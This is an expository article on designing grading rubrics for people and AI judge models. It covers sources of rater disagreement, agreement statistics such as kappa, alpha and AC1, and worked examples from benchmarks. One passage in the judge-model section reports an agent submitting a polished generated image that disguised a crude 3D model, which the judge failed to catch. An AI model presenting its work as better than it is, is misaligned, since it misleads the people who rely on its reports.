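# Writing evaluation rubrics that different raters apply the same way: techniques and limits

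## What a rubric is and how one instruction comes to have two readings

A rubric is a set of written instructions for grading an answer. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays, and examination boards use them to hold many markers to one standard. AI developers use them to measure how well a language model answers questions or serves customers, and increasingly use the resulting grades in training. In each case, several raters (the people or programs that apply the rubric) work from the same text, and their grades are of little use if an answer passes with one rater and fails with another.

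A complete rubric has four parts. Criteria state the requirements, ideally one each. Levels describe how well an answer can meet a criterion, and they range from pass or fail to a scale of ten points or more. Examples are answers that someone has already graded. A scoring rule combines the results for each criterion into one verdict. A simple scoring guide from a 1969 study of student writing at the City University of New York had five criteria (ideas, organization, sentence structure, wording and mechanics) and three levels (superior, average and unacceptable).

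Many rubrics in daily use are incomplete. Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant, "Can I return opened headphones?" The assistant has been given the shop's policy: "Items may be returned within 30 days. Opened audio items only if faulty." To check the assistant's replies, someone at the shop writes a first rubric of one sentence: "The reply is helpful and grounded in the policy." (A reply is grounded if the sources given to the assistant support the reply's claims.) This rubric has two criteria and an implied pass or fail, but no examples and no scoring rule beyond the word "and". Most people would accept it but then grade the same replies differently, often for reasons other than carelessness.

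### Kinds of rubric and kinds of rater

Rubrics differ in how finely they divide the judgment. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, distinguishes three types. With a holistic rubric, the rater gives one overall judgment. With an analytic rubric, the rater scores several qualities separately. An atomic rubric breaks each quality into yes-or-no statements, so the rater judges only whether something is present, not how much of it there is. The survey defines a rubric as a set of explicit criteria, organized in a stated way, that a rater can separate from one another and check independently. By that definition, a holistic rubric is only a forerunner of a rubric.

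Some people defend overall grading because it is quick and lets a rater weigh how the parts of an answer work together. But it is awkward for anyone who wants raters to agree, because different overall scores don't show what the raters disagreed about, and two raters can give the same score for opposite reasons.

A second choice is whether to write a single rubric for all tasks or a new one for each. The shop's sentence is general enough to work equally well for questions about delivery or warranties, but it relies on words like "helpful", which each rater has to interpret afresh for each question. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, is at the other extreme. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 dialogues, or nearly ten for each. Such criteria can name the exact facts a good answer needs, but writing them takes a great deal of expert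 time, which is why many developers now have language models draft them.

The rater may be a person, a language model or a plain computer program. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from the AI company Anthropic, compares the three. A program that checks an answer against fixed conditions is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it rejects valid answers in a form its author did not foresee. Human experts give the most trusted judgments, but they are slow and expensive. A language model used as a rater, or judge model, can grade free-form text in bulk, but it may return different verdicts on the same answer, and its users have to check it against human graders. Only the program does not have to interpret the rubric during grading, because its author did so while writing the code.

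### Two experts and the reasonable rater

Anthropic's practical target is a task on which "two domain experts would independently reach the same pass/fail verdict." Its guide applies the same standard to the criteria that judge models use, because vague rubrics produce inconsistent judgments. Independence matters because two experts who discuss a case can reach the same verdict with almost any rubric.

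A good rubric needs this kind of agreement, but agreement is not enough. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, point out that raters can agree with one another while all misreading the concept in the same way. Their verdicts then lack validity, meaning that they do not measure the quality they are meant to measure.

The word "expert" is also a problem, because experts who trained together share habits that can fill gaps in the rubric's text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared judge models with human raters and found that the models came closest to the humans where a level's description referred to something a reader can see in the text. The models matched the humans less well, and all differed in the same direction, where a level seemed to depend on an unwritten convention, such as marking a language learner's essay against other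 learners' essays. The models may have applied the descriptions literally, but the study could not separate this explanation from others, such as a tendency to avoid top marks. Agreement between any two reasonable raters, including one who has only the written rubric to go on, is still a stricter target than agreement among colleagues who share the rubric author's habits.

"Reasonable" needs a definition, because otherwise raters could defend any reading as reasonable. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, base theirs on how courts read laws. A reading of a rule is reasonable if it relies on the rule's text, if a legal or practical reason supports it, and if the reasoning that leads to the verdict is coherent and free of contradiction. A rater who fails the shop assistant's reply for lacking a greeting, just because they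 like greetings, does not rely on the text. One who takes "the policy" to mean the shop's privacy policy relies on the text but has no good reason to read it that way. A rater who fails one reply for mentioning a fee absent from the policy, then passes another that mentions the same fee, is inconsistent. If the remaining raters still disagree once such raters are excluded, the problem lies in the rubric or the material being graded.

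They often do disagree. He and colleagues took 56 rules adapted from the written principles Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, and asked five judge models whether replies in 1,000 real conversations complied with each. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of them. Some of these disagreements must be mistakes by the models. But when the researchers told all the models how to read the five most disputed rules (narrowly or broadly, for example), disagreement generally fell, so at least some of it came from the models reading the rules differently.

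### Five sources of different verdicts

Ambiguity is the source of two readings in the strict sense, because the wording itself has two or more distinct meanings. Suppose the assistant replies, "Only if they are faulty. Please bring your receipt." The policy doesn't mention receipts. One rater fails the reply because they take "grounded in the policy" to mean that the policy supports every claim in the reply. Another passes it because they take the phrase to mean that the answer to the customer's question comes from the policy. Both readings are reasonable by the definition above. Labelling tasks have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of raters who must mark names as places or organizations in a text that begins "Berlin decided". Berlin is a city, but here the name stands for a government, so raters could choose either label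 unless the guidelines cover such cases.

Trained examiners can give very different scores when they read the same instruction differently, as a study of a Thai bar examination shows. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave three qualified examiners the same essays, model answers and official grading regulation. The regulation sorts essays by whether the final answer is right and by the quality of the reasoning, from "unusable" to "very good". One candidate reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the code that the model answer treats as decisive. The examiners gave the essay 1, 7 and 8 points out of ten. They agreed that the citation was missing, but the strict examiner held that reasoning without it is unusable, which caps the score at 1, while the other two treated the omission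 as a flaw in otherwise good reasoning. The regulation contains no rule for choosing between these readings, and each side applied its own reading again to two more essays with the same gap. Scores were close on the ten answers to the other two questions, where the regulation was clear. Fifteen answers are a small sample, but the pattern is hard to attribute to careless marking.

Judge models can hide an ambiguity without resolving it. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses a rubric that OpenAI uses to detect political bias in ChatGPT. The rubric contains terms such as "objectivity" and "legitimate viewpoints", which people from different political traditions understand differently, but the judge model must apply one meaning to return a score. In the Thai study, 22 of 26 judge models scored the disputed essays in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and none consistently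 applied the strict reading. Anyone who consulted only the models would have seen broad agreement on a point the regulation leaves open.

Vagueness is a different defect from ambiguity, although people often use the two words interchangeably. A vague term has one meaning but no sharp boundary. Two raters may agree that a helpful reply lets the customer know what to do next, yet disagree about whether "Only if they are faulty" is helpful enough, because it gives the rule but leaves out where to take the headphones and what the shop will do about them. The Thai regulation is vague too, since it ranks "acceptable" reasoning above "somewhat acceptable" reasoning without describing either. A rough way to tell the two defects apart is to ask raters to put the criterion in their own words. If their paraphrases differ, the criterion is probably ambiguous. If the paraphrases match but the verdicts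 differ, it is more likely vague.

Even two clear criteria can favor different replies. A fuller reply than the curt one might be "Only if they are faulty. If they are, any of our branches will swap them on the spot." It is more helpful, but nothing in the policy supports the promise of a swap. When raters pass or fail each reply on its own, the word "and" means that a reply must meet both criteria. When they have to choose the better reply or give a score out of ten, the rubric has no rule for weighing one quality against the other. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using the question "How can I get to campus?" One answer names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the other recommends a single option in a few words. Two raters could give identical scores on all four criteria and still disagree about which answer is better. The first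 answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30 if breadth and cost carry most of the weight, and loses by the same margin if decisiveness and brevity do. A rater who picks a winner therefore has to supply weights that the rubric leaves out.

Sometimes raters disagree because the source material is ambiguous, even though the rubric is clear. Suppose the assistant replies, "Yes, if they are faulty and you bought them within the last 30 days." Whether the policy supports this depends on how its two sentences relate. The second may add a condition to the first, so that opened headphones must be both faulty and bought within the last 30 days. Or it may set a separate rule for opened audio items, which requires only a fault and has no time limit. The policy does not make clear which is meant. Two raters who understand "grounded" the same way can therefore disagree about this reply, and they cannot learn what the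 shop intended from any rewording of "grounded".

The task itself can have the same kind of gap. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark that gives AI agents technical jobs in a command-line terminal and grades them with test programs. Anthropic reports that an audit of it found a task that asks for a script but doesn't say where to save it, while the tests look for the script at one particular path. An agent can do everything the task asks and still fail. The test program is a consistent rater, so running it twice would not expose the problem. The disagreement appears only when a person grades the same work against the task as written.

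In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, Bercovich (2026), a reviewer for Terminal-Bench, asks for instructions specified well enough that any solution that meets them will pass the tests. Task authors fall short of this, he says, because they already know the right answer and don't notice that their solution relies on knowledge the task never supplies. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, despite extensive review before release. In 57% of those 28, the instructions and the tests did not match. For example, one task about speeding up a database query failed agents that altered the database file, although the instructions did not forbid this. According to the release note for the repaired version (Terminal-Bench, 2026), the same task's instructions also asked for one dialect of the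 query language while its tests expected another. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench had to fix 19 more tasks for unclear specification or unreliable behaviour.

That leaves ordinary rater error, where no reasonable reading of the rubric supports the verdict. For example, the assistant replies, "Yes, within 30 days," and a tired rater who read only the first sentence of the policy passes it. In interviews by Harvey and colleagues, people who run labelling projects attributed most errors to fatigue and to shortcuts such as judging by keywords. Judge models don't get tired, but their scores for the same answer can still vary. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had three leading models grade the same fifteen answers three times, at the setting that is supposed to make a model's output repeatable. One model's scores barely changed. The other two models' scores had average standard deviations of 0.25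 and 0.39 points on the ten-point scale, and for one answer the standard deviation exceeded a full point.

### What a rubric writer can remove

Two of the five sources are missing words, which a writer can supply, but only after someone has noticed the problem. If "grounded" has two meanings, a sentence can specify which one applies, and if helpfulness and grounding can conflict, a rule can rank or weigh them. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) makes the same distinction for a language-labelling task. It treats underspecified guidelines as a design flaw that clearer instructions can address, and ambiguity in the content itself as a separate problem.

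The writer can reduce vagueness by moving the boundary to something raters can see, but some cases will still be borderline. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* observes that even under a fairly detailed rubric, a judge model has to decide whether a borderline case fits.

The shop has to fill the gap in its returns policy. A rubric can include instructions for raters who encounter the gap, and Anthropic advises letting judge models answer "Unknown" when they lack information, but neither measure settles whether a customer with faulty headphones has 30 days or longer. The Terminal-Bench problem was easier to fix because the people who maintained the tests could also rewrite the task. Most rater error also can't be fixed by changing the rubric's wording. A short, plain rubric gives raters less to overlook, and beyond that, Harvey and colleagues suggest retraining raters, giving them feedback and removing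 unreliable ones.

Their list of sources, drawn from 132 publications and ten interviews, has two entries that don't fit neatly into any of the five. One is subjectivity, where the verdict depends on the rater's values or beliefs. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a review of research on rater disagreement, describes one study of offensive language in which subjectivity was the main source. In the headphones case, it comes from the vague word, because how much a curt reply helps depends partly on what a rater thinks a shop owes its customers. A writer can reduce it by stating which standard applies. The other entry is identity, which no rewording can fix because the wrong kind of rater did the work, as when a language model answers in place of the people whose preferences a survey was meant to collect.

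People who mistake the source of a disagreement usually blame the raters, and the mistake can be expensive. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated widespread disagreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of workers, although disagreement on that scale more likely came from unclear instructions or unusable material. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021), a study of guidelines for crowd workers, suggests checking whether an expert can use the guidelines to identify the right verdict. The expert can do this if the rater made an error, but not if the guidelines are ambiguous for that item.

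## Measuring whether raters reach the same verdict

Evaluators need to measure how often raters disagree before they can trace the disagreements to their source. They usually have two or more raters judge the same answers independently, then compare the verdicts. Several statistics can summarize this comparison as a single number, but one can suggest high agreement and another low agreement for the same set of verdicts.

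### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of answers on which two raters give the same verdict. With three or more raters, researchers usually average it over all pairs. It is easy to understand and belongs in any report on a rubric. But raters who ignore the answers also agree some of the time. For example, two people who each toss a coin for every verdict will match on about half the answers.

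Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. If A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

The top line is the agreement the raters achieved beyond chance, and the bottom line is the most they could have achieved. Kappa is 1 when they always agree, 0 when they do no better than chance, and negative when they do worse. For pass-or-fail verdicts, C depends on how often each rater passes an answer. If one passes a share p of the answers and the other a share q, then

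C = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

which is the probability that both pass an answer plus the probability that both fail it, if their verdicts are unrelated.

Suppose two raters grade 100 answers and each passes 50. They both pass 45, both fail 45, and disagree on the other ten. Percent agreement is 90%, C (the agreement expected by chance) is 0.5, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.8. Now suppose each rater passes only five answers, with no overlap. They both fail 90, so percent agreement is still 90%, but C is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05. Kappa is negative because the raters agreed slightly less often than would be expected if each had picked five answers to pass at random.

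Real results usually fall between these two. In *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), two judge models applied 931 yes-or-no criteria to the output of three AI research assistants. The judges agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts, but kappa was only 0.53 because judges with their pass rates would have agreed on about 54% by chance.

Cohen's kappa is for two raters and unordered categories. Fleiss' kappa handles larger groups, and weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on a scale. Partial credit can matter a great deal, because unweighted kappa treats a rater who is one step off the same as one who is at the wrong end of the scale. On four scaled criteria for chatbot replies, Rao and Callison-Burch found that a judge model matched the reference score exactly in 38–58% of cases but came within one step of it in 85–93%.

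Krippendorff's alpha covers all these situations, and it also works when some raters skipped some answers. Klaus Krippendorff developed it for researchers who classify the content of texts. It counts disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − D / E

D is the observed disagreement. E is the disagreement expected between pairs of verdicts drawn at random from a pool of all raters' verdicts. For pass or fail, every disagreement counts the same. For numerical scores, a common choice is to square the distance between them, so the Thai bar examiners' scores of 1, 7 and 8 for one essay would produce disagreements of 36, 49 and 1. In the example where each rater passes half, the pool holds 100 passes and 100 fails, E is about 0.503, and alpha is 0.80. Where each passes five, E is about 0.095 and alpha is −0.05. Alpha and kappa are almost the same when two raters grade every answer and have similar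 pass rates. Alpha is the better choice when many raters each grade a different selection of answers.

### Is kappa unfair when nearly everything fails?

Many statisticians object to the result of −0.05. In what they call the kappa paradox, raters agree on nearly everything, yet kappa is low because one verdict is rare. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* describes this as highly contradictory, and Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, go further and call kappa biased under such conditions. The problem is familiar in medicine, where most patients don't have the disease doctors are looking for.

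These papers favour an alternative called AC1, devised by the statistician Kilem Gwet. It keeps kappa's formula but replaces C with 2m(1 − m), where m is the raters' average pass rate. According to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, Gwet argues that chance agreement should never exceed 0.5, whereas kappa allows values up to 1. When each rater passes five answers in 100, chance agreement under AC1 is only 0.095.

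| | Each rater passes 50 of 100 | Each rater passes 5 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Share of one rater's passes that the other also passes | 90% | 0% |

The last row is the best argument for kappa. AC1 is 0.89 for two raters who never pass the same answer, so that score doesn't show whether their verdicts can be used to find the good answers. Kappa's low value describes these raters fairly, because two people who knew only that most answers are bad would also produce about 90 shared fails.

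Still, kappa is unstable when passes are rare. If the two raters had both passed one answer, with their pass rates unchanged, kappa would have risen from −0.05 to 0.16. In the sample where each passes half, one more shared pass would have raised it only from 0.80 to 0.84. It is better to test the raters on a sample with more answers that might pass than to switch statistics, because a different statistic would still rest on few passes. It is also better to publish the full counts (both pass, both fail, and each kind of split) so that readers can calculate whichever coefficient they trust. Kappas from samples with very different pass rates should not be compared as if they were on the same scale.

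### The Remote Labor Index

Rare passes affect the Remote Labor Index, one of the best-known tests of what AI agents can do at work. It gives agents freelance projects that human professionals have already completed, such as animations, floor plans and data analysis. For each project, three independent raters compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The majority verdict is used. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports 94.4% agreement between raters. The best agent at the time passed 2.5% of the projects.

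Two raters who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95.1% of the time, so the 94.4% agreement is poor evidence that the raters could recognise acceptable work. It isn't evidence that they couldn't, either. The 2.5% pass rate was calculated after voting, which discards any pass that only one rater gave, so individual raters may have passed more projects. Kappa would be slightly below zero if each rater passed 2.5%, but about 0.41 if each passed 5%, because chance agreement would then be 90.5%. Calculating kappa requires the individual pass rates, which can't be worked out from the majority verdicts.

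The paper has better evidence for its verdicts than the agreement figure. The researchers checked every pass by hand, and two of them regraded 50 randomly chosen projects and found none that the raters had wrongly failed. The raters also compared pairs of AI deliverables, choosing the better one or calling a tie, and no verdict was rare in this task. They agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and picked opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases.

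Scores have since risen considerably. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a score of 41.3% on the index for that model. Two raters who each gave passes at random 41.3% of the time would agree on only 51.5% of verdicts. Raters with a kappa of 0.5 would agree on about 98% of verdicts at the old pass rate and about 76% at the new one, although they would be equally reliable by that measure. To reach 94.4% agreement at the new rate, they would need a kappa of about 0.88.

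The work is also harder to judge now. In 2025 many failures were obvious. Raters found corrupted files in 17.6% of deliverables and incomplete work in 35.7%. They could stop as soon as they found a critical flaw, and took 11.4 minutes on average. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI work became more complex, and suggested countering this with more experienced raters and more time per project. But Scale AI's public leaderboard for the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* still showed the 94.4% agreement figure when the top score had reached 15.8%. Someone has to measure agreement again on the newer work and publish each rater's pass rate with it.

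### Entropy over a panel of readings

Kappa and alpha summarise a whole batch of verdicts. They can show that a criterion causes trouble, but not whether raters read it in two ways or in five. To find that out, a rubric writer can ask a panel of readers what the criterion means, sort the replies into distinct readings, and measure how evenly the panel divides. A common measure is entropy, which comes from information theory:

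H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of readers who hold a given reading, and the sum runs over all readings. If 12 readers split 9 to 3, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.81 bits. A unanimous panel has an entropy of 0, an even split between two readings gives 1 bit, and four equally popular readings give 2 bits.

Entropy is useful for comparing drafts of a criterion because it requires no correct answer and no assumption about chance. But it rises steeply near unanimity. One dissenter among 12 people produces 0.41 bits, about half as much as three dissenters do, and that one person may just have been careless. Small panels also give imprecise estimates. With a 9-to-3 split, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the wider population that holds the majority reading runs from 43% to 95%. The result also depends on who sorts the replies, because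 that person has to decide when two paraphrases express the same reading.

Readers can interpret a criterion differently and still reach the same verdict on an answer, so calculating the entropy of the panel's verdicts on a few real answers is also worthwhile. If 12 readers split 9 to 3 over the meaning but all pass the same answers, the writer can make revising that criterion a low priority.

### Repeated grading and rewording

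Two raters can disagree because they read the rubric differently, or because one of them would have given another verdict on another day. To separate these causes, each rater has to grade the same answers twice under the same rubric. Suppose two raters read a criterion the same way, but each departs from their usual verdict on a random 5% of answers. Each will then agree with themselves about 90.5% of the time (1 − 2 × 0.05 × 0.95), and with each other equally often. If they agree with each other on only 80% of answers, the gap of about ten points comes from a stable difference between them, such as a different reading or a stricter standard. Human raters need time between the two rounds, or they will remember what they decided.

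*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) applied the same method to 25 judge models, comparing two wordings of an instruction instead of two raters. The researchers gave the models 880 items, each under two instructions meant to be equivalent, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Each judge answered both wordings twice. The researchers subtracted each judge's agreement with itself when the wording was identical from its agreement across the two wordings, so that ordinary inconsistency did not count as sensitivity to wording.

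Rewording lowered agreement by an average of 18.1 percentage points across the judges when they scored the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. The average drop was 5.7 points when they judged whether statements were true, 4.5 when they chose the better of two responses, and 3.4 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. Much of the difference came from the five-point scale. When the researchers collapsed the coherence scores into high and low, the drop shrank to 7.4 points.

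Subtracting a judge's agreement with itself after rewording from its agreement under the same wording can understate the effect of wording, as Bellibatlu and colleagues explain. One judge, a small Llama model, agreed with itself on every summary when the wording stayed the same but on only 66.8% after rewording. One version of DeepSeek scored 63.0% and 62.8%, but this small drop doesn't show that it was indifferent to wording, because it was already so inconsistent that its agreement had little room to fall. For a pass-or-fail verdict, the expected loss of agreement equals the square of the difference between the judge's pass rates under the two wordings. A judge that goes from always passing an answer to always failing it loses all its agreement, while one that goes from passing it 60% of the time to 40% loses only four percentage points, even though its most likely verdict has also flipped.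 The researchers therefore drew no conclusion about any judge on a task where it agreed with itself less than 90% of the time.

The study includes no OpenAI models, and nobody outside the project checked that the paired instructions mean the same thing. After accounting for the tendency of models from the same company to behave alike, the researchers could show an effect large enough to matter in practice only for coherence and factual accuracy. The method is still a clear advance on studies that count every changed verdict as an effect of wording.

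Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found much larger effects. For each of several tasks, they gave five judge models an original instruction and four rewordings. Fleiss' kappa was 0.89 when a model received the same instruction five times at almost zero temperature (the setting that controls randomness), but it averaged 0.40 across the rewordings. It fell less, to 0.69, when judges checked whether an answer followed from given evidence, and more, to 0.28, when they scored open-ended replies out of ten. The researchers cite an earlier study in which rewording the guidelines for human annotators lowered kappa only from 0.81 to 0.72.

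Some of that drop may be legitimate. In one of their pairs, one instruction asks whether a response is "understandable" and the other asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", and a dense reply could reasonably pass the first and fail the second. Human annotators saw some differences too, giving the pairs an average score of 76 out of 100 for whether both instructions asked for the same evaluation. Inconsistency can also easily be mistaken for an effect of wording. Subasic and colleagues found that repeating the identical instruction at a temperature of 0.7 gave a kappa of just 0.39.

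### What counts as acceptable agreement

Most published cut-offs for kappa go back to a 1977 paper by J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch. They called values of zero or less poor, values above zero and up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that they admitted these bands were arbitrary but still recommended them as a guideline. Subasic and colleagues treat 0.61, the bottom of the "substantial" band, as the generally accepted minimum. Krippendorff sets a stricter minimum of 0.80 for alpha, though he allows tentative conclusions down to 0.667.

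The bands are even less reliable when people apply them to a different coefficient. In the personality-disorder study that compared kappa with AC1, agreement between one pair of clinicians was 0.565 by kappa ("moderate") and 0.757 by AC1 ("substantial"). The radiology guide warns against using Landis and Koch's bands for AC1. Yet *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of scans of artificial hips and knees, uses 0.80 as the threshold for excellent agreement for both coefficients.

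A cut-off for raw agreement is even worse. Remote Labor Index revised its instructions until raters agreed on at least 85% of a random subset of projects. When almost everything fails, raters could reach that level by failing every project without examining any of them. An average over a whole rubric can also hide a bad criterion. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test of AI research assistants, the two judges disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis but on only 14–15% of those about listing items or depth.

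How much agreement is enough depends on what the verdicts are for. A kappa of 0.6 may be enough to compare two systems over thousands of answers, because random disagreements partly cancel out, but it is much too low if each verdict decides whether a candidate passes an exam.

### Agreement among judge models

Judge models can agree with one another well enough to meet any of these cut-offs and still disagree with people. They learn from overlapping data by similar methods, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite research by Kohli on nine leading judge models from seven families, whose errors overlapped so much that the nine provided only about as much information as two independent judges. The judge models' broad agreement on the disputed Thai bar essays may likewise partly reflect shared errors.

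The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* compares a judge model with human raters on the Remote Labor Index. The judge opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the agent's work. The team tuned its threshold so that it passed about as much of the earlier agents' work as the raters did, 3.3%. On newer agents, it passed far more than the raters did. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, against 6.25% for the raters, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, against 8.33%. Even if the judge passed every GPT-5.5 project that the raters passed, they rejected about two thirds of the projects it passed, and its kappa with them was at most 0.47.

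The same judge ranked the agents in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Rank correlation measures only how well the orders match, so it can be high even when the judge's pass rates are far from the human ones. A high correlation is enough for tracking which agent is ahead, but not for estimating how much work an agent can do.

The Center for AI Safety attributes the error to the judge's poor use of professional software, a weakness it shares with the agents it grades. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, while its actual 3D model was crude and untextured. Judges that can't open and inspect the 3D model will miss this, however well they agree with one another. To find such errors, people have to grade a sample of the same work, including work from the newest agents. How often those people agree with one another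 is then the standard for how often the judge should agree with them. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, the automated grader fell about five percentage points short of that standard.

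## Writing a single criterion: splitting, defining and setting the pass mark

An agreement statistic can show that raters disagree about a criterion, but someone still has to find wording that they will apply the same way. The shop's rubric, "The reply is helpful and grounded in the policy," needs most of the usual fixes. Splitting it at "and" is the easiest one to start with, because it is hard to locate a defect when one verdict covers two requirements.

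### Splitting compound requirements

Rao and Callison-Burch advise that each criterion measure one quality. Their example of a criterion that measures more than one is "The response is accurate and well-written." The shop should therefore judge "The reply is grounded in the policy" and "The reply is helpful" separately.

"Helpful" probably still combines several requirements. The shop's staff might want a reply to answer the question, give the customer a next step and be short. To check whether two requirements are separate, a writer can look for a reply that meets one and misses the other. "Only if they are faulty" answers the question briefly but offers no next step, so the next step needs its own criterion.

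Without that check, splitting can produce criteria that reward the same thing twice. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014), in *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*, found this in a rubric for marking children's stories in Western Australia. One criterion gave credit for a beginning and a complication, and another for two or more connected ideas, but a story with a beginning and a complication almost has to contain two connected ideas. Recursive Rubric Decomposition, an automated method that Malaquias (2026) describes in *Prosa*, splits coarse criteria into finer ones and then removes any that overlap or conflict.

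### Observable wording and definitions

Words like "helpful" and "short" require a judgment but don't specify what raters should look for. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a question about how well a sentence keeps to standard grammar with the question "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" Two raters who disagree about the second can look up the word. But spelling is only a small part of writing well, so the clearer question measures less. Similarly, Rao and Callison-Burch prefer "The response cites at least three peer-reviewed sources" to "The response demonstrates excellent research", but a response could pass by citing three irrelevant papers. Replacing a judgment word usually takes more than one observable fact, and some of the word's meaning will still be lost.

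For the shop, "helpful" can become "The reply includes at least one step the customer can take next, such as contacting the shop." Raters then no longer have to decide for themselves what counts as helpful.

Rao and Callison-Burch provide evidence on how much observable wording improves agreement. They grouped their two judge models' verdicts on AI research assistants by keywords in the criteria. A criterion could fall into more than one group.

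| What the criterion asks for | Verdicts compared | Judges disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical threshold | 30 | 36.7% |
| Critical analysis | 513 | 27.9% |
| A mention of something | 1,107 | 21.5% |
| An explanation | 2,061 | 21.1% |
| A comparison | 597 | 19.8% |
| A list of items | 27 | 14.8% |
| Depth | 84 | 14.3% |
| All criteria | 2,793 | 21.5% |

The high figure for critical analysis fits the advice to avoid judgment words, but other rows do not. The judges disagreed about whether a report mentions something as often as they disagreed overall, even though mentions should be easy to check. They disagreed least about depth, which seems subjective. The figure for numerical thresholds is alarming but comes from only ten criteria, each applied to three assistants. Rao and Callison-Burch caution that the comparison doesn't show that rewriting criteria would improve agreement. The criteria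 also differ in subject and difficulty, so raters might disagree about critical analysis however carefully the criteria are worded.

"Grounded" needs a definition instead of an observable substitute, because it has two distinct meanings. The shop could write, "Grounded means that the policy supports every condition the reply sets for a return and every promise it makes about returns." The reply that adds "Please bring your receipt" and the one that promises to swap faulty headphones on the spot would then both fail, because the policy supports neither. A definition only works if its words are plainer than the word it explains, so defining "helpful" as "useful to the customer" would not help raters.

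### Stating the needed facts

To apply the criterion "The reply answers the question correctly," each rater must first work out the correct answer from the policy. The writer can instead work it out once and put it in the criterion: "The reply states that the customer can return opened headphones only if they are faulty." Raters can then check the reply against that sentence without interpreting the policy.

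Writing the answer down also exposes gaps in the source, such as the unclear time limit for faulty headphones. Until the shop settles the limit, the criterion should require only the fault condition, so that mentioning a time limit does not affect a reply's score on this criterion.

Raters can still disagree about a criterion that names a definite fact. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a judge model on university chemistry answers that human graders had already marked against 27 yes-or-no criteria. For the criterion that two particular electrons experience the same core charge, the model matched the graders on 94% of answers, with a kappa of 0.87. For the criterion that the frequency of light is proportional to its energy, it matched them on only 68%, with a kappa of 0.37. Each figure comes from about 30 students, so the exact values mean little. Students can express a fact loosely or only imply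 it, and raters then have to decide whether the answer is close enough to meet the criterion.

### Setting the pass mark

The pass mark is the point at which an answer goes from failing to passing. Every criterion has one, even if its author never wrote it down. Suppose a criterion requires the assistant to tell the customer that only faulty items can be returned. If the assistant says, "You can send them back if there's something wrong with them, otherwise not," it conveys that meaning without using the word "faulty". Adding "Any wording with this meaning passes" to the criterion settles whether this answer passes.

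In one chemistry question, students had to explain how potential energy relates to the energy needed to remove an electron, and the rubric had separate criteria for full and partial explanations. On the partial criterion, the judge model agreed with the human graders on only 5 of 32 answers, with a kappa of −0.39, far worse than chance. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute this to the model giving credit for partial explanations where the graders had not, a known difficulty in automated grading. The wording may also have contributed. A full explanation also explains part of the relationship, so a literal reader could pass it on both criteria, whereas the graders seem to have kept the partial mark for students who fell short of a full explanation. Wording the partial criterion as "Explains part of the relationship but not all of it" would have ruled out the literal reading.

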